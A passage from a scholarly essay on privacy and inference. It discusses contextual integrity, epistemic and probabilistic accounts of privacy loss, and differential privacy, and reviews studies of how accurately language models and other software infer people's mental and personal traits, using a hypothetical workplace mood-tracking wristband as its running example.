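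The analogy shows that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. But a bomb is objectionable because of what it can do, and Mainz already allows that people can misuse their conclusions. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to the dispute. A cancer survivor, who is legally entitled not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers, tells a chatbot about a fear of the cancer returning and later asks it for help with an insurance form. Drawing on its memory of the earlier conversation, the chatbot drafts answers that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as higher-risk. KC and colleagues argue that every step is lawful and that the harm appears only in the whole chain. A follower of Mainz could reply that one step was wrong, because the chatbot carried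 a health conversation into an insurance application. KC and colleagues' own analysis supports this reply, since they treat a similar transfer, from health advice to an email to a colleague, as a breach of contextual norms.

Contextual integrity also handles the case of Tim, the neighbour who can't help guessing how Jones votes, better than Rumbold and Wilson's account does. People often guess their neighbours' politics, and no norm forbids it, so Tim does nothing wrong by listening to Jones talk about his truck. A political campaign that bought the same prediction about thousands of truck owners would need a separate justification.

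### Brain data in three settings

Susser and Cabrera (2023), in *Brain Data in Context*, consider three settings and use existing privacy theory to challenge the claim that neural data need their own privacy right.

Clinicians and researchers use brain imaging to plan surgery and look for markers of mental illness. A hospital might sell this information or lose it in a breach. But the move from paper charts to electronic records has already sent patients' information to cloud companies, insurers and researchers they did not expect to have it. If patients trust their doctors less as a result, they may share less with them, which makes good care harder.

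In criminal justice, developers claim that brain scans can reveal lies by detecting differences in blood oxygen, and lawyers have submitted such results to courts in the United States and India. Susser and Cabrera doubt the science, and they point out that police already obtain a great deal of personal data from private platforms, which people gave in a different setting.

Companies including Google and Disney have studied, for marketing, whether brain responses reveal what people think of products. Advertisers claim that online behaviour can reveal similar things. Leaked Facebook documents described tools that could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt "anxious" or "overwhelmed", without any brain data.

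Susser and Cabrera conclude that the privacy concerns about brain data are "urgent but not novel". Brain data may be revealing, hard to control and unpredictable in what they show, but so are the data that phones and websites collect. They worry that a campaign for special rights would divide privacy advocates and weaken the case for better general laws. They hold this view "at least for now", and say the risks will grow if the technology does what its developers promise.

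Their comparisons are persuasive against the claim that neural data are unique, but they don't show that inference raises no new problem, because Facebook's tool for detecting anxious teenagers also relied on inference. Mühlhoff could accept the comparison and conclude that brain scanners and social media both cause the harm he describes. The case for treating inference as familiar therefore depends on whether the five parameters can account for it.

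### Can everything be inferred from everything?

If any data could reveal any fact, "type of information" would be a useless parameter. Pulse readings and shopping lists would both be mental health data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call the underlying claim "everything from everything" and use "privacy nihilism" for giving up on data categories because of it. Many laws rely on such categories. The European Union, Canada and China, for instance, all give extra protection to health data.

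They think people often exaggerate what AI can infer, and they blame a practice they call conceptual overfitting. Ordinary overfitting happens when a model learns accidental features of its training data, whereas conceptual overfitting happens when developers force a complex concept onto data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it, usually because the data are easy to get.

One of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples is Reece and Danforth's 2017 study of Instagram photos. The researchers paid online workers to complete a standard depression questionnaire, classified them as depressed or healthy from their answers, and trained a model to predict these labels from the colours in their photos. They concluded that the photos contained markers of depression. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that the study used a questionnaire score in place of a diagnosis, while clinicians use such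 questionnaires alongside interviews, medical history and physical examinations. By contrast, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, learned from a databank that more than 50,000 biologists had built up since 1971.

The wristband vendor's method is much like the Instagram study's, because it also uses questionnaire answers in place of diagnoses. Pulse and skin conductance may be more closely connected to mood than photo colours are, but the vendor would have to explain that connection, not just report a high test score.

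The criticism has limits, because a prediction can be right fairly often even if nobody can say why, and an employer can act on a bad prediction as easily as on a good one. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that AI inference poses a serious challenge to privacy rules even if it can't reveal everything. Their argument is a reason for lawmakers to keep data categories, but it doesn't protect Ruth from a poorly designed wristband.

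They turn to the other four parameters for protection. Inference most weakens rules based only on the type of data, such as those that let data brokers collect anything "public". Lawmakers could reclassify pulse as sensitive, but researchers might find that some other measurement reveals the same thing. Lawmakers could instead limit who receives information and on what terms. HIPAA already specifies who may receive some kinds of health information and what they may do with it. A rule could also forbid wellness vendors to tell employers anything about an individual's mental health. That rule would still use a category of information, but it would apply regardless of what data the vendor had used.

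### Inferences that stay inside one organisation

The conclusion step in the wristband scheme is harder for the theory, since nothing obviously passes from one party to another if the vendor calculates Ruth's estimate and keeps it. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that contextual integrity leaves out inferred information and so cannot judge the many AI services that constantly make inferences. This goes too far, because Nissenbaum discusses inferred pregnancy and sexual orientation at length. She concedes only that raw signals, which she calls "data primitives", mean little to people until someone interprets them, so no privacy norm applies to them directly. She describes a manufacturer of smart building systems who insisted that privacy was irrelevant to his product because it recorded only temperature, light and motion, although such readings can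 reveal where people are.

Defenders can reply that the inference is itself a flow. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent handling a woman's loan infers that she is a woman in a small town, and the paper describes this inference as a flow that she "did not initiate and could not have refused". Similarly, one could say that the vendor received information about Ruth's mood when she sent it her pulse. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "flow", but it fits the Facebook example, where the breach is that Facebook has information it should have only if the user posts it.

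Another reply is to add use as a sixth parameter. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged this, and Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded. One reason is that a company can buy another company to get data that the two could not otherwise have shared. With a use parameter, running depression software on fitness readings could be a breach even if the result never left the vendor's computer. Automatically changing Ruth's shifts could also be a breach. But adding the parameter would amend the theory, which weakens the claim that existing theory already covers inference.

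Secrecy causes a further difficulty. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) objects that contextual integrity assumes people can recognise their own context, and that someone who thinks she is just shopping may not know that the shop is inferring her health. A breach doesn't depend on the victim noticing it, since a doctor who secretly sells patients' records still breaks confidence, but people can't complain about an inference they don't know about. Nissenbaum would therefore make companies open their inferences to inspection and prove that the results do no harm, including to people the software has wrongly flagged. But if a program uses Ruth's readings to set her shifts without ever labelling her depressed, an inspector may find no inference to object to.

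### Practices without settled norms

Susser and Cabrera admit that no norms yet govern how brain data circulates, so an analyst can't ask whether a new flow breaks them. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that norms don't cover every possible flow. In such cases, Nissenbaum recommends describing the flow and then going straight to interests, values and the purposes of the setting. She adds that any account of privacy based on social norms has the same difficulty.

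Without an existing norm, however, the analyst has to make an ordinary moral argument, and people who disagree about what employers are entitled to know will reach different verdicts. In the wristband case, the verdict can depend heavily on how the vendor's list is first described. Few norms restrict the list if it is described as "fitness data", but strong norms do if it is described as "mental health information". Nissenbaum's view that inferred information needs its own norms favours the second description, but an employer who rejects that view will not accept her verdict.

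Software designers face this problem in practice. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reports that attempts to build the theory into software tend to use fixed norms from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the designers' own judgement. Fixed norms fit poorly with a theory about norms that vary and change.

A norm can also become established and still be bad. Gajavalli and colleagues argue that once posting photos online is normal, Nissenbaum's theory can't identify anything wrong with it, even when new software can turn old photos into fake pornography. Similarly, if every employer issued mood-tracking wristbands for twenty years, staff would come to expect them. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms have only a presumption in their favour, which an analyst can overturn by showing that they are unfair or defeat the purposes of their setting.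 This is a good answer to the charge that her theory is conservative, but it means that analysts must decide the hardest cases by judging what is fair rather than by applying the norm.

### Mistakes about whether a norm still applies

Rumbold and Wilson object instead that Nissenbaum overlooks people who know that a privacy norm exists but wrongly believe that it has lapsed. In their view, Samaritans misread what people were doing when they tweeted in public and concluded that Twitter's privacy norms no longer applied to those people, rather than assuming that Twitter had none. They say that to explain this mistake, we need to know how people keep or waive their rights, as well as which norms belong to which setting.

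A defender of contextual integrity can explain much of what went wrong with Samaritans Radar without a theory of waiving. Someone who tweets publicly sends a remark to anyone who wants to read it. Radar's alerts came from a different sender, contained a different type of information and were sent on different terms, without that person's knowledge. Permission for the tweet therefore did not settle whether the alert was acceptable. Samaritans could have discovered this by comparing the two flows of information.

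Rumbold and Wilson's complaint has more force where the terms include consent. Suppose Ruth's form said the vendor could use her readings "to support staff wellbeing". An analyst can list consent as the transmission principle, but the five parameters don't determine whether Ruth's signature counts as consent to an estimate of her mood. The analyst needs a separate account of how people give up their rights. *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* offers one and says that, with modifications, it can fit contextual integrity. The paper agrees that Radar was wrong but rejects Rumbold and Wilson's reasoning.

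## Whether a probable or false conclusion takes away privacy

An analyst can ask whether the vendor sent Ruth's estimate to the right people on the right terms without deciding how reliable it is, but it is harder to set reliability aside when asking whether she has lost any privacy. The vendor has a probability that Ruth is depressed, not a diagnosis, and she may not be. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is a loss of privacy, partly because they measure the loss against different starting points.

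### Knowledge, belief and raised confidence

Many philosophers who define privacy by access mean access to facts. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, calls this the epistemic account. On his formulation, you have privacy against someone over a fact about you if and only if that person neither knows nor rationally believes it. So someone who reads your diary reduces your privacy by learning facts about you.

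Writers disagree about how well founded an observer's belief must be to reduce someone's privacy. Schneider (2025) reports in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?* that David Matheson requires knowledge, while Martijn Blaauw and Carissa Véliz think that even a lucky guess can reduce privacy. Don Fallis excludes true beliefs that have no connection to the fact. Hernández also rejects lucky guesses and requires a true belief with some "epistemic merit", such as a justification, a reliable method or a causal link to the fact. Véliz argues that a lucky guess should count if its consequences are indistinguishable from those of a justified belief. Hernández replies that consequences affect how bad a loss of privacy is but shouldn't decide whether one occurred.

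Klemens Kappel says only that privacy depends inversely on epistemic access, which leaves room for degrees. Cofone and Robertson's *Privacy Harms* (2018) builds a model around degrees, using Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities in light of evidence, to express the idea that privacy depends on how much other people know about you. On this model, an observer can reduce your privacy without believing anything outright.

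In both of the following cases, Ruth is depressed. In the first, her manager believes she is because of a baseless hunch. In the second, he reads the software's estimate of a six in ten chance that she is depressed and keeps an open mind.

| What the observer needs | Does the hunch reduce Ruth's privacy? | Does the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Matheson) | No | No |
| True belief, even by luck (Véliz) | Yes | No |
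| True belief with some merit (Hernández) | No | No |
| Confidence raised by evidence (Cofone and Robertson) | No | Yes |

Predictive software usually produces a probability, so a strict belief requirement would exempt most of what it does, however badly a manager then treated Ruth. Munch's notion of credal privacy, which protects people against others' degrees of confidence, would cover these cases. Blaauw's view might cover them too, because he says that you have full privacy over a truth only if certain other people stand in no epistemic relation to it, and assigning it a well-founded probability could be one such relation.

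### When the conclusion is false

The software will also flag people who aren't depressed. If Ruth is one of them and her manager believes the estimate, he has learned nothing true about her mood, so most versions of the epistemic account imply that she has lost no privacy in that respect.

Blaauw defends this result with a story. John's mother has misled him into thinking that his father was a convicted murderer, and he is too embarrassed to tell anyone. According to Blaauw, John only thought that he had privacy over this, since "there was nothing to be private about". Schneider adds a sequel in which a visitor opens a letter from John's mother about the murder and believes it, and another in which the visitor then tells all his friends. John might be relieved to learn that the story was false, but he could still reasonably be angry with the visitor. Schneider tries to explain what the visitor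 did wrong.

Defamation, the wrong of spreading damaging falsehoods, explains only part of it, because a visitor who reads the letter and keeps quiet has told nobody anything. Defamation also leaves out flattering mistakes. In another of Schneider's cases, a proud mother posts her adult son's excellent exam results against his wishes, and the results turn out to be wrong. Schneider thinks that people who invade privacy check claims about others too thoroughly, whereas people who defame others don't check thoroughly enough.

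American privacy law covers some falsehoods through the tort of false light, which applies to publicity that gives a highly offensive and false impression of someone. Cofone and Robertson think the privacy tort protects reputation as well as privacy, which helps explain why it includes a rule about falsehoods. But false light, in its standard form, requires publicity to a wide audience and at least reckless disregard for the truth. A vendor that honestly trusts its software and sends one mistaken estimate to one manager meets neither condition.

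Kappel distinguishes violating someone's right to privacy from reducing their privacy. In his example, someone breaks into a neighbour's house and reads a letter in German from a neo-Nazi party. Because his German is poor, the intruder concludes that the neighbour is a member, when the party was rejecting the neighbour's application. Kappel holds that the intruder violated the neighbour's right to privacy without reducing his privacy. Munch and Mainz reply that a right to privacy should protect privacy itself, so Kappel still needs to explain what the right protects on his view.

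Munch has since offered one. He argues that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry, which means having a question in mind and taking steps to answer it. He imagines Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. Linda's privacy is intact, yet Shoshana has violated her right by inquiring into her private affairs. The wristband scheme fits this account well because the vendor ran software to find out which staff were depressed, and so inquired into everyone it scanned, whatever the answers. The account fits less well if the software only adjusts shifts and nobody set out to learn anything about mood. But Munch allows that this wrong can be committed carelessly, as when a man playing with an X-ray machine points it at what he takes to be a bare wall, and careless software design might count too.

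Schneider makes two proposals of her own. Anyone who is certain that only facts can be private can say that the visitor attempted to violate John's privacy. The visitor meant to learn something private, did everything necessary to learn it, and failed only by chance. But Schneider thinks this doesn't go far enough. Suppose an employer secretly opens a letter telling an employee that she has Covid. On this view, he violated her privacy if the test was right, but only attempted to if it was a false positive. Even with a false positive he learns some truths, such as that she took a test, but these aren't what she minds him knowing. Similarly, someone who hacked into a medical database and read hundreds of records would violate the privacy only of patients with accurate diagnoses.

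She therefore prefers to weaken the truth condition, so that a false belief can reduce someone's privacy if it is warranted or rational, or perhaps if it comes from an authentic source. Invented rumours would not reduce privacy, because the people who make them up aren't trying to find anything out. She compares this to discrimination, where an employer who mistreats someone he takes for a member of a religious minority discriminates against them even if he is mistaken about their religion.

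She keeps at least one condition. Pierre Le Morvan describes a "propositional" kind of privacy that others reduce by taking any attitude to a claim about you, including speculation. On that definition, Schneider reduced her colleagues' privacy just by wondering whether any of them were ill.

Weakening the truth condition has an awkward consequence for software, because Ruth's privacy complaint about a false estimate becomes stronger as the evidence behind the estimate improves. If the vendor had estimated mood from shoe size, its estimate would have no warrant, and Ruth might lose no privacy even though a manager who trusted it would treat her just as badly. Schneider could reply that the manager's belief is rational if he has good reason to trust the vendor. She could also accept that Ruth loses no privacy, since nobody can learn Ruth's mood from her shoe size. An assessment of the scheme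 would then need to record the harm to wrongly flagged staff separately from their loss of privacy.

False conclusions can also lead people to give up true information. Véliz describes a woman who responds to rumours about her sex life by revealing that she is single and celibate, and Ruth might have to show her manager her medical history to clear her name. Schneider points out that such losses are only indirect, because a victim may never hear the rumour or may decide not to answer it. She also thinks a bare denial reveals very little. People presume by convention that their colleagues aren't depressed, even though nearly a third of US adults report having been depressed at some time, so a denial only restores that presumption.

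### Cofone's gradual losses

Cofone develops the probabilistic account in his 2023 book *The Privacy Fallacy*. According to Zeide's *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (2024), Cofone thinks a person loses some privacy if Google gets better at estimating what she would pay for a flight, even if she never finds out and nothing happens to her as a result.

Losses are extremely common on this account, so Cofone doesn't treat them as wrongs. He reserves "privacy harm" for the wrong of causing other people unjustified losses for private gain. He judges whether one has occurred by who is involved, what type of information it is, and how they collected, processed or shared it. A reply to Zeide on Balkinization (2025), a legal blog that hosted a symposium on the book, applies this to constant monitoring at work. Any monitoring reduces employees' privacy, and exploitative monitoring is a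 privacy harm whether or not they suffer material consequences.

Zeide finds it unclear how far this extends beyond companies seeking profit. A school that monitors its pupils' messages to prevent self-harm may discourage them from reading and writing freely, even though it isn't exploiting them for gain.

False conclusions raise another difficulty. When the vendor's estimate of the probability that Ruth is depressed rises from 10% to 60%, we can measure its gain by how far the estimate moved or by how much closer it came to the truth. If Ruth is depressed, both measures show a gain. If she isn't, the first measure still shows a gain, but the vendor knows less about her than before, because the probability it gives to the truth has fallen from 90% to 40%.

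An estimate can also become more accurate without anyone minding much. Suppose Tom is not depressed, and the software lowers its estimate of the chance that he is from 10% to 2%. The vendor has learned something about him, but it only confirms what his colleagues presumed. Ruth's complaint seems to depend less on the size of the change in her estimate than on its direction, away from the ordinary presumption that she is well.

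Cofone needs an answer for false labels because one of his main examples involves them. TransUnion, a US credit reporting agency, wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists, and the Supreme Court dismissed most of their claims because they couldn't prove that any third party had seen the reports. Cofone uses the case to criticise the law for ignoring harms that have no material consequences. The company seems to have wronged these people, but it is harder to say that it learned more about them.

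### Differential privacy

Computer scientists have an exact definition of privacy loss, but it answers a narrower question. Differential privacy is a standard for programs that release results from a collection of personal records. It requires that every possible result be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the collection. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states it as follows. A randomised program K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

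Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that has a 20% chance of appearing without your record can have at most about a 22.1% chance with it. The rule applies in both directions, so the chance also can't fall below about 18.1%.

The program must therefore use some randomness. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) illustrates this with randomised response, a survey method that social scientists developed for embarrassing questions. Suppose Ruth's employer used it to ask all 1,000 staff whether they were depressed. Each person tosses a coin in private. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. Anyone who gets heads tosses again, and says yes for heads and no for tails.

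Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 staff are depressed. On average, 150 of them and 200 of the others will say yes, which is 35% of the staff. The employer can double this figure and subtract 50 points to recover the true rate of 20%. No individual has admitted to being depressed, because many people who aren't depressed also say yes.

A yes is still evidence, however. Only 150 of the 350 people who say yes are depressed, but an employer who started at 20% should now put the chance for each of them at about 43%. Depressed staff are three times as likely to say yes as other staff, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. Differential privacy therefore applies to probable conclusions too, by limiting how far a person's own record can shift them.

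### The smoker and the insurer

Differential privacy does not protect a person from conclusions that can be drawn from other people's records. In Dwork's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary go up. They would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study, so the finding harmed her, not her participation. Dwork adds that the finding may also help Mary by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

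To compare the two effects, suppose the insurer already knows that Mary smokes, puts her risk of cancer at 1% before the study, and will raise this to 15% if the study finds the link. Suppose also that the study uses an ε of 0.1 and would have a 5% chance of missing the link without Mary's record. If she takes part, that chance must lie between about 4.5% and 5.5%. Her decision therefore changes her chance of paying more by about half a percentage point at most.

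| Situation (illustrative figures) | Insurer's estimate of Mary's risk, on average |
|---|---|
| No study | 1% |
| Study without Mary's record | 14.3% |
| Study with Mary's record | Between 14.2% and 14.4% |

The averages are slightly below 15% because the study might miss the link. If it finds the link, the insurer's odds that Mary will get cancer rise about seventeenfold. That is a very large loss of privacy if the loss is measured from what the insurer believed before the study. Differential privacy instead measures it from what the insurer would have believed if the study had gone ahead without her.

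The guarantee does protect the fact of whether Mary took part in the study. If the insurer thought it equally likely that she had or hadn't, the published results could raise its estimate that she had to 52.5% at most. But Dwork and Roth say explicitly that people's secrets might not stay secret. A health survey may discover early signs of an illness that let others draw firm conclusions about someone who never took part.

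In the wristband scheme, the vendor could use differential privacy to protect the volunteers who answered its questionnaire. This would not protect Ruth, because the vendor runs the finished model on her own readings.

### Whether the smoker lost privacy

Dwork and Roth accept that people know more about the smoker after the study, but they deny that anyone leaked his information. They argue mainly that no useful study could pass a test that compares what people believed before and after it. Someone who wrongly thought that everybody had two left feet would learn from almost any medical database that a given patient probably had one left foot and one right. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise objects that such a test treats even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation.

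In 2021, this disagreement became part of a public argument over the US census. Kenny and colleagues had used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate when they used data that the Census Bureau had protected with differential privacy, so the researchers concluded that the protection might not be universal. Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) that the predictions reflected a general relationship between names, places and ethnicity, which the census exists to reveal. They argued that calling this a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

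*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) shows that whether an inference counts as a privacy attack depends on how it is made, not just on its precision. In a test of its older methods, the Census Bureau's attack inferred race and ethnicity with 75% precision for 85% of respondents. With the newer, protected data, guessing that each person belongs to the majority group on their census block gives 75% precision for 98% of respondents, and is right every time for 11% of them. The note calls this guess a "non-attack", because the Bureau intends people to be able to learn which group is the majority on a block.

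Researchers disagree in a similar way about machine learning. Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that uses a patient's genome to set the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and showed that someone who knows the dose can infer something about the genome. In lecture slides on whether inference breaches "privacy", Shmatikov (2017) recommends "Statistical inference considered harmful", a 2016 post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. On Dwork's test, there is no breach if patients outside the training data are just as exposed as those in it, but a patient outside it may still mind that someone can infer something about her genes from her prescription.

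The objection about science is strong against anyone who counts every change in belief as a privacy violation. It has little force against Cofone, who can say that smokers lost some privacy when scientists linked smoking to cancer, but that nobody wronged them. For the same reason, calling an inference "science" doesn't settle whether a particular company may use it on a particular person.

Bun and colleagues also defend the discovery of a pattern more successfully than its application to an individual. They say that a prediction of ethnicity is not about the individual, because it changes if she moves house. Mary's insurer, however, applies the finding to her and charges her more. If she told the insurer that she smoked before the study showed the danger, she revealed little at the time, but the same fact now costs her money. Ruth is in a similar position if she agreed to share her pulse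 before anyone had linked it to depression. Differential privacy was not meant to protect people from this. Mary can use it to judge whether joining the study is safe, but not whether to tell her insurer that she smokes.

### What evidence could decide

"Privacy loss" can mean a change from what an observer believed before, or a change from what the observer would have believed without a person's record. No experiment could show which meaning is correct, and the two suit different decisions. A statistical agency that publishes results needs to know what each respondent risks by answering. An employee deciding whether to wear a wristband needs to know how much the vendor will learn from her readings beyond what it could guess from her age and job.

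Whether false beliefs can reduce privacy is also partly a choice of definition. Schneider treats it as one when she recommends a concept that protects people from false beliefs that expose them just as true ones do. But her recommendation rests on a factual premise, which researchers could test by comparing how managers treat staff whom the software flags wrongly, staff it flags correctly, and staff it doesn't flag. If managers treat both flagged groups alike, a definition that protects only those flagged correctly overlooks people in the same predicament.

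Researchers could also find out how high an estimate has to be before managers act on it. If many managers pass over an employee at 30%, which is too low for anyone to say that they believe she is depressed, the belief requirement would miss much of what staff have reason to fear. The vendor could also run its software with and without the wristband readings to measure how much each person's readings affect the estimate. If the readings hardly change it, Ruth's case is close to that of a smoker whose insurer applies a general finding. If they change it a lot, the vendor has learned something from Ruth herself that it could not have learned from studies of other people.

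## How accurately mental and bodily states can be inferred

Several arguments about inference depend on how well it works. Munch compares predicting a secret with X-raying a safe, but only for cases where the two give about equally strong evidence. Prégent assumes in the examples that the software recognises emotions perfectly, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum think people often exaggerate what AI can infer. Researchers have tested inferences from text, wearable sensors, faces, voices and brain scans, with very uneven results. Even software that tests well can mislead a manager. If it flags Ruth as depressed, the chance that it is right depends partly on how common depression is among the staff.

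### From an accuracy figure to one employee

A depression test's sensitivity is the share of depressed people it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 staff are depressed, and that the wristband software's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%.

| Illustrative figures | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
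| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged staff, about 31%, are depressed. The software gets 80% of each group right, but the group without depression is nine times as large, so its mistakes there swamp its successes elsewhere. If p is the share of people who have a condition, the chance that a flagged person has it is

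(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

which here is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18).

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 90% of the staff. A flag still raises Ruth's chance of being depressed from 10% to 31%, while the chance for an unflagged colleague falls below 3%. But if the sensitivity stayed at 80%, the specificity would have to reach about 94% before a flag meant a 60% chance of depression, and about 98% to match the 85% in Munch's comparison with the X-ray.

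The same software could estimate how many staff are depressed much more accurately than it could identify which ones are. An employer that knew both error rates could use the 260 flags to estimate that 100 employees are depressed, much as it could with the coin-tossing survey. A company that only wanted to know whether depression was a problem among its staff would not need to identify anyone.

Many studies also report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

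### Text and conversation

*Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Its model reached an AUC of 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. It was much less accurate at predicting life satisfaction. Those predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with the volunteers' questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

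Ten years later, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that a general-purpose language model could make such inferences without special training. GPT-4 read Reddit comments and guessed the writers' attributes, such as location, age, sex and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In the paper's best-known example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", which is a clue to location because drivers make this manoeuvre in Melbourne.

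In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that searches the web to profile a person, starting with little more than a name and affiliation. Its profiles were over 90% factually accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The facts in them were public or followed from public sources, so the result shows how cheaply a stranger can find out where someone studied, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a stranger can find out how that person feels.

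Even attributes as basic as age can be hard to infer from real conversations. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, a language model that anyone can download, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, on a measure that combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of people in each group it found. A perfect score is 1.

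The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to treat technical conversation as a sign that a user was a man and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as people from other countries, often Britain or the United States. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. If an employer used such a model, its errors would fall mostly on staff who didn't fit the stereotypes, and an average score wouldn't show this.

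Mental states are harder still to infer. In the test closest to private life, *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) obtained the private Instagram messages of 80 American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts, about 2.4 million in all. Ten language models read each participant's messages from a 30-day period and predicted their answers to eight questionnaires on such things as hostility from peers, how often participants discussed mental health online, and whether they felt supported. None of the questionnaires was a depression scale.

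The models did best on events that leave a trace in messages. With the better of two ways of searching the messages, their predictions correlated with participants' own answers at 0.38 for how often they discussed mental health, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for hostility from peers. For the other five questionnaires, including those on support, belonging and disturbed sleep, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06, which is no better than guessing. The models often took a kind message from a friend as evidence that the participant felt supported, when the participant's answers showed otherwise.

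Ding and colleagues also found that predictions can seem accurate without distinguishing between people. The predictions for belonging were off by about a quarter of the scale's length on average, but fell in the right quarter of the scale only 24% to 32% of the time. A model can get such results by giving nearly everyone a middling score, so a vendor could advertise a respectable average error for a model that cannot identify people who feel alone.

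The researchers kept the messages on secure computers, so they could use only models that anyone can download and run. The strongest commercial models might interpret the messages better, but they would have the same incomplete evidence, since a message can show that a friend offered comfort without showing how the recipient felt.

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) tested inference on simulated conversations based on 240 profiles from a US national health survey. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, played each person discussing their troubles, with instructions to keep personal matters vague, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 to infer 21 attributes from each transcript. It found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation, and its first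 answer was right for 76.5% of those, so on average it recovered about a third of the profile.

Its accuracy on mental health varied with the question. It correctly inferred whether someone had a mental health condition about 95% of the time, how depressed they were 73% of the time, and how often they felt depressed 51% of the time. The right answer was reportedly among its first three guesses 94.3% of the time, but one of the measures has only three possible answers, so three guesses on that measure would almost always include the right one.

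These figures probably overstate what a real conversation reveals about mental health, because the model playing the user was given the answers in advance and told to act them out. When Wang and colleagues compared the simulations with transcripts of real counselling, they found evidence of how depressed the speaker was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones. Real clients revealed their age and sex more often than simulated users did. The totals also include attributes that the simulated user stated outright, so they measure disclosure and inference together. A real user who seeks help for depression has often disclosed the most sensitive fact before any software infers anything.

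Real ChatGPT histories support this caution. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8), which measures depression symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of these participants, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

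About 5.7% of the high-scoring group's ChatGPT conversations concerned mental health, compared with 3.1% in the other group, and the high scorers used it more between 11 pm and 5 am. But the best model for predicting who had a high score had an AUC of only 0.591. It found just under half of the people with high scores, and only 34% of those it flagged had one, compared with 25% of all participants. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the signal is too weak for screening. Their simple model counted kinds of words, so a current language model might find more in the same histories.

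Personality is no easier to infer. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models had limited success matching the speakers' scores on a standard personality questionnaire.

Reviews of research on depression and language report much better results. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined 43 studies and found an average accuracy of 80%. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined 15 models and found an average correlation of 0.605 between prediction and depression status. The correlation was 0.688 for models trained on clinicians' diagnoses and 0.500 for those trained on questionnaire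 scores.

Part of the difference comes from the source of the text. In Fisher and colleagues' review, accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews, in which an interviewer prompts people to talk about how they have been, and 75% for answers to open-ended questions. More than half of the studies used one collection of 189 interviews or its extensions. Fisher and colleagues also took the best result from each study that tried several models, which favours results that were high by chance. Accuracy fell to 71% when they gave equal weight to depressed and non-depressed people, because some studies had many more of one group than the other.

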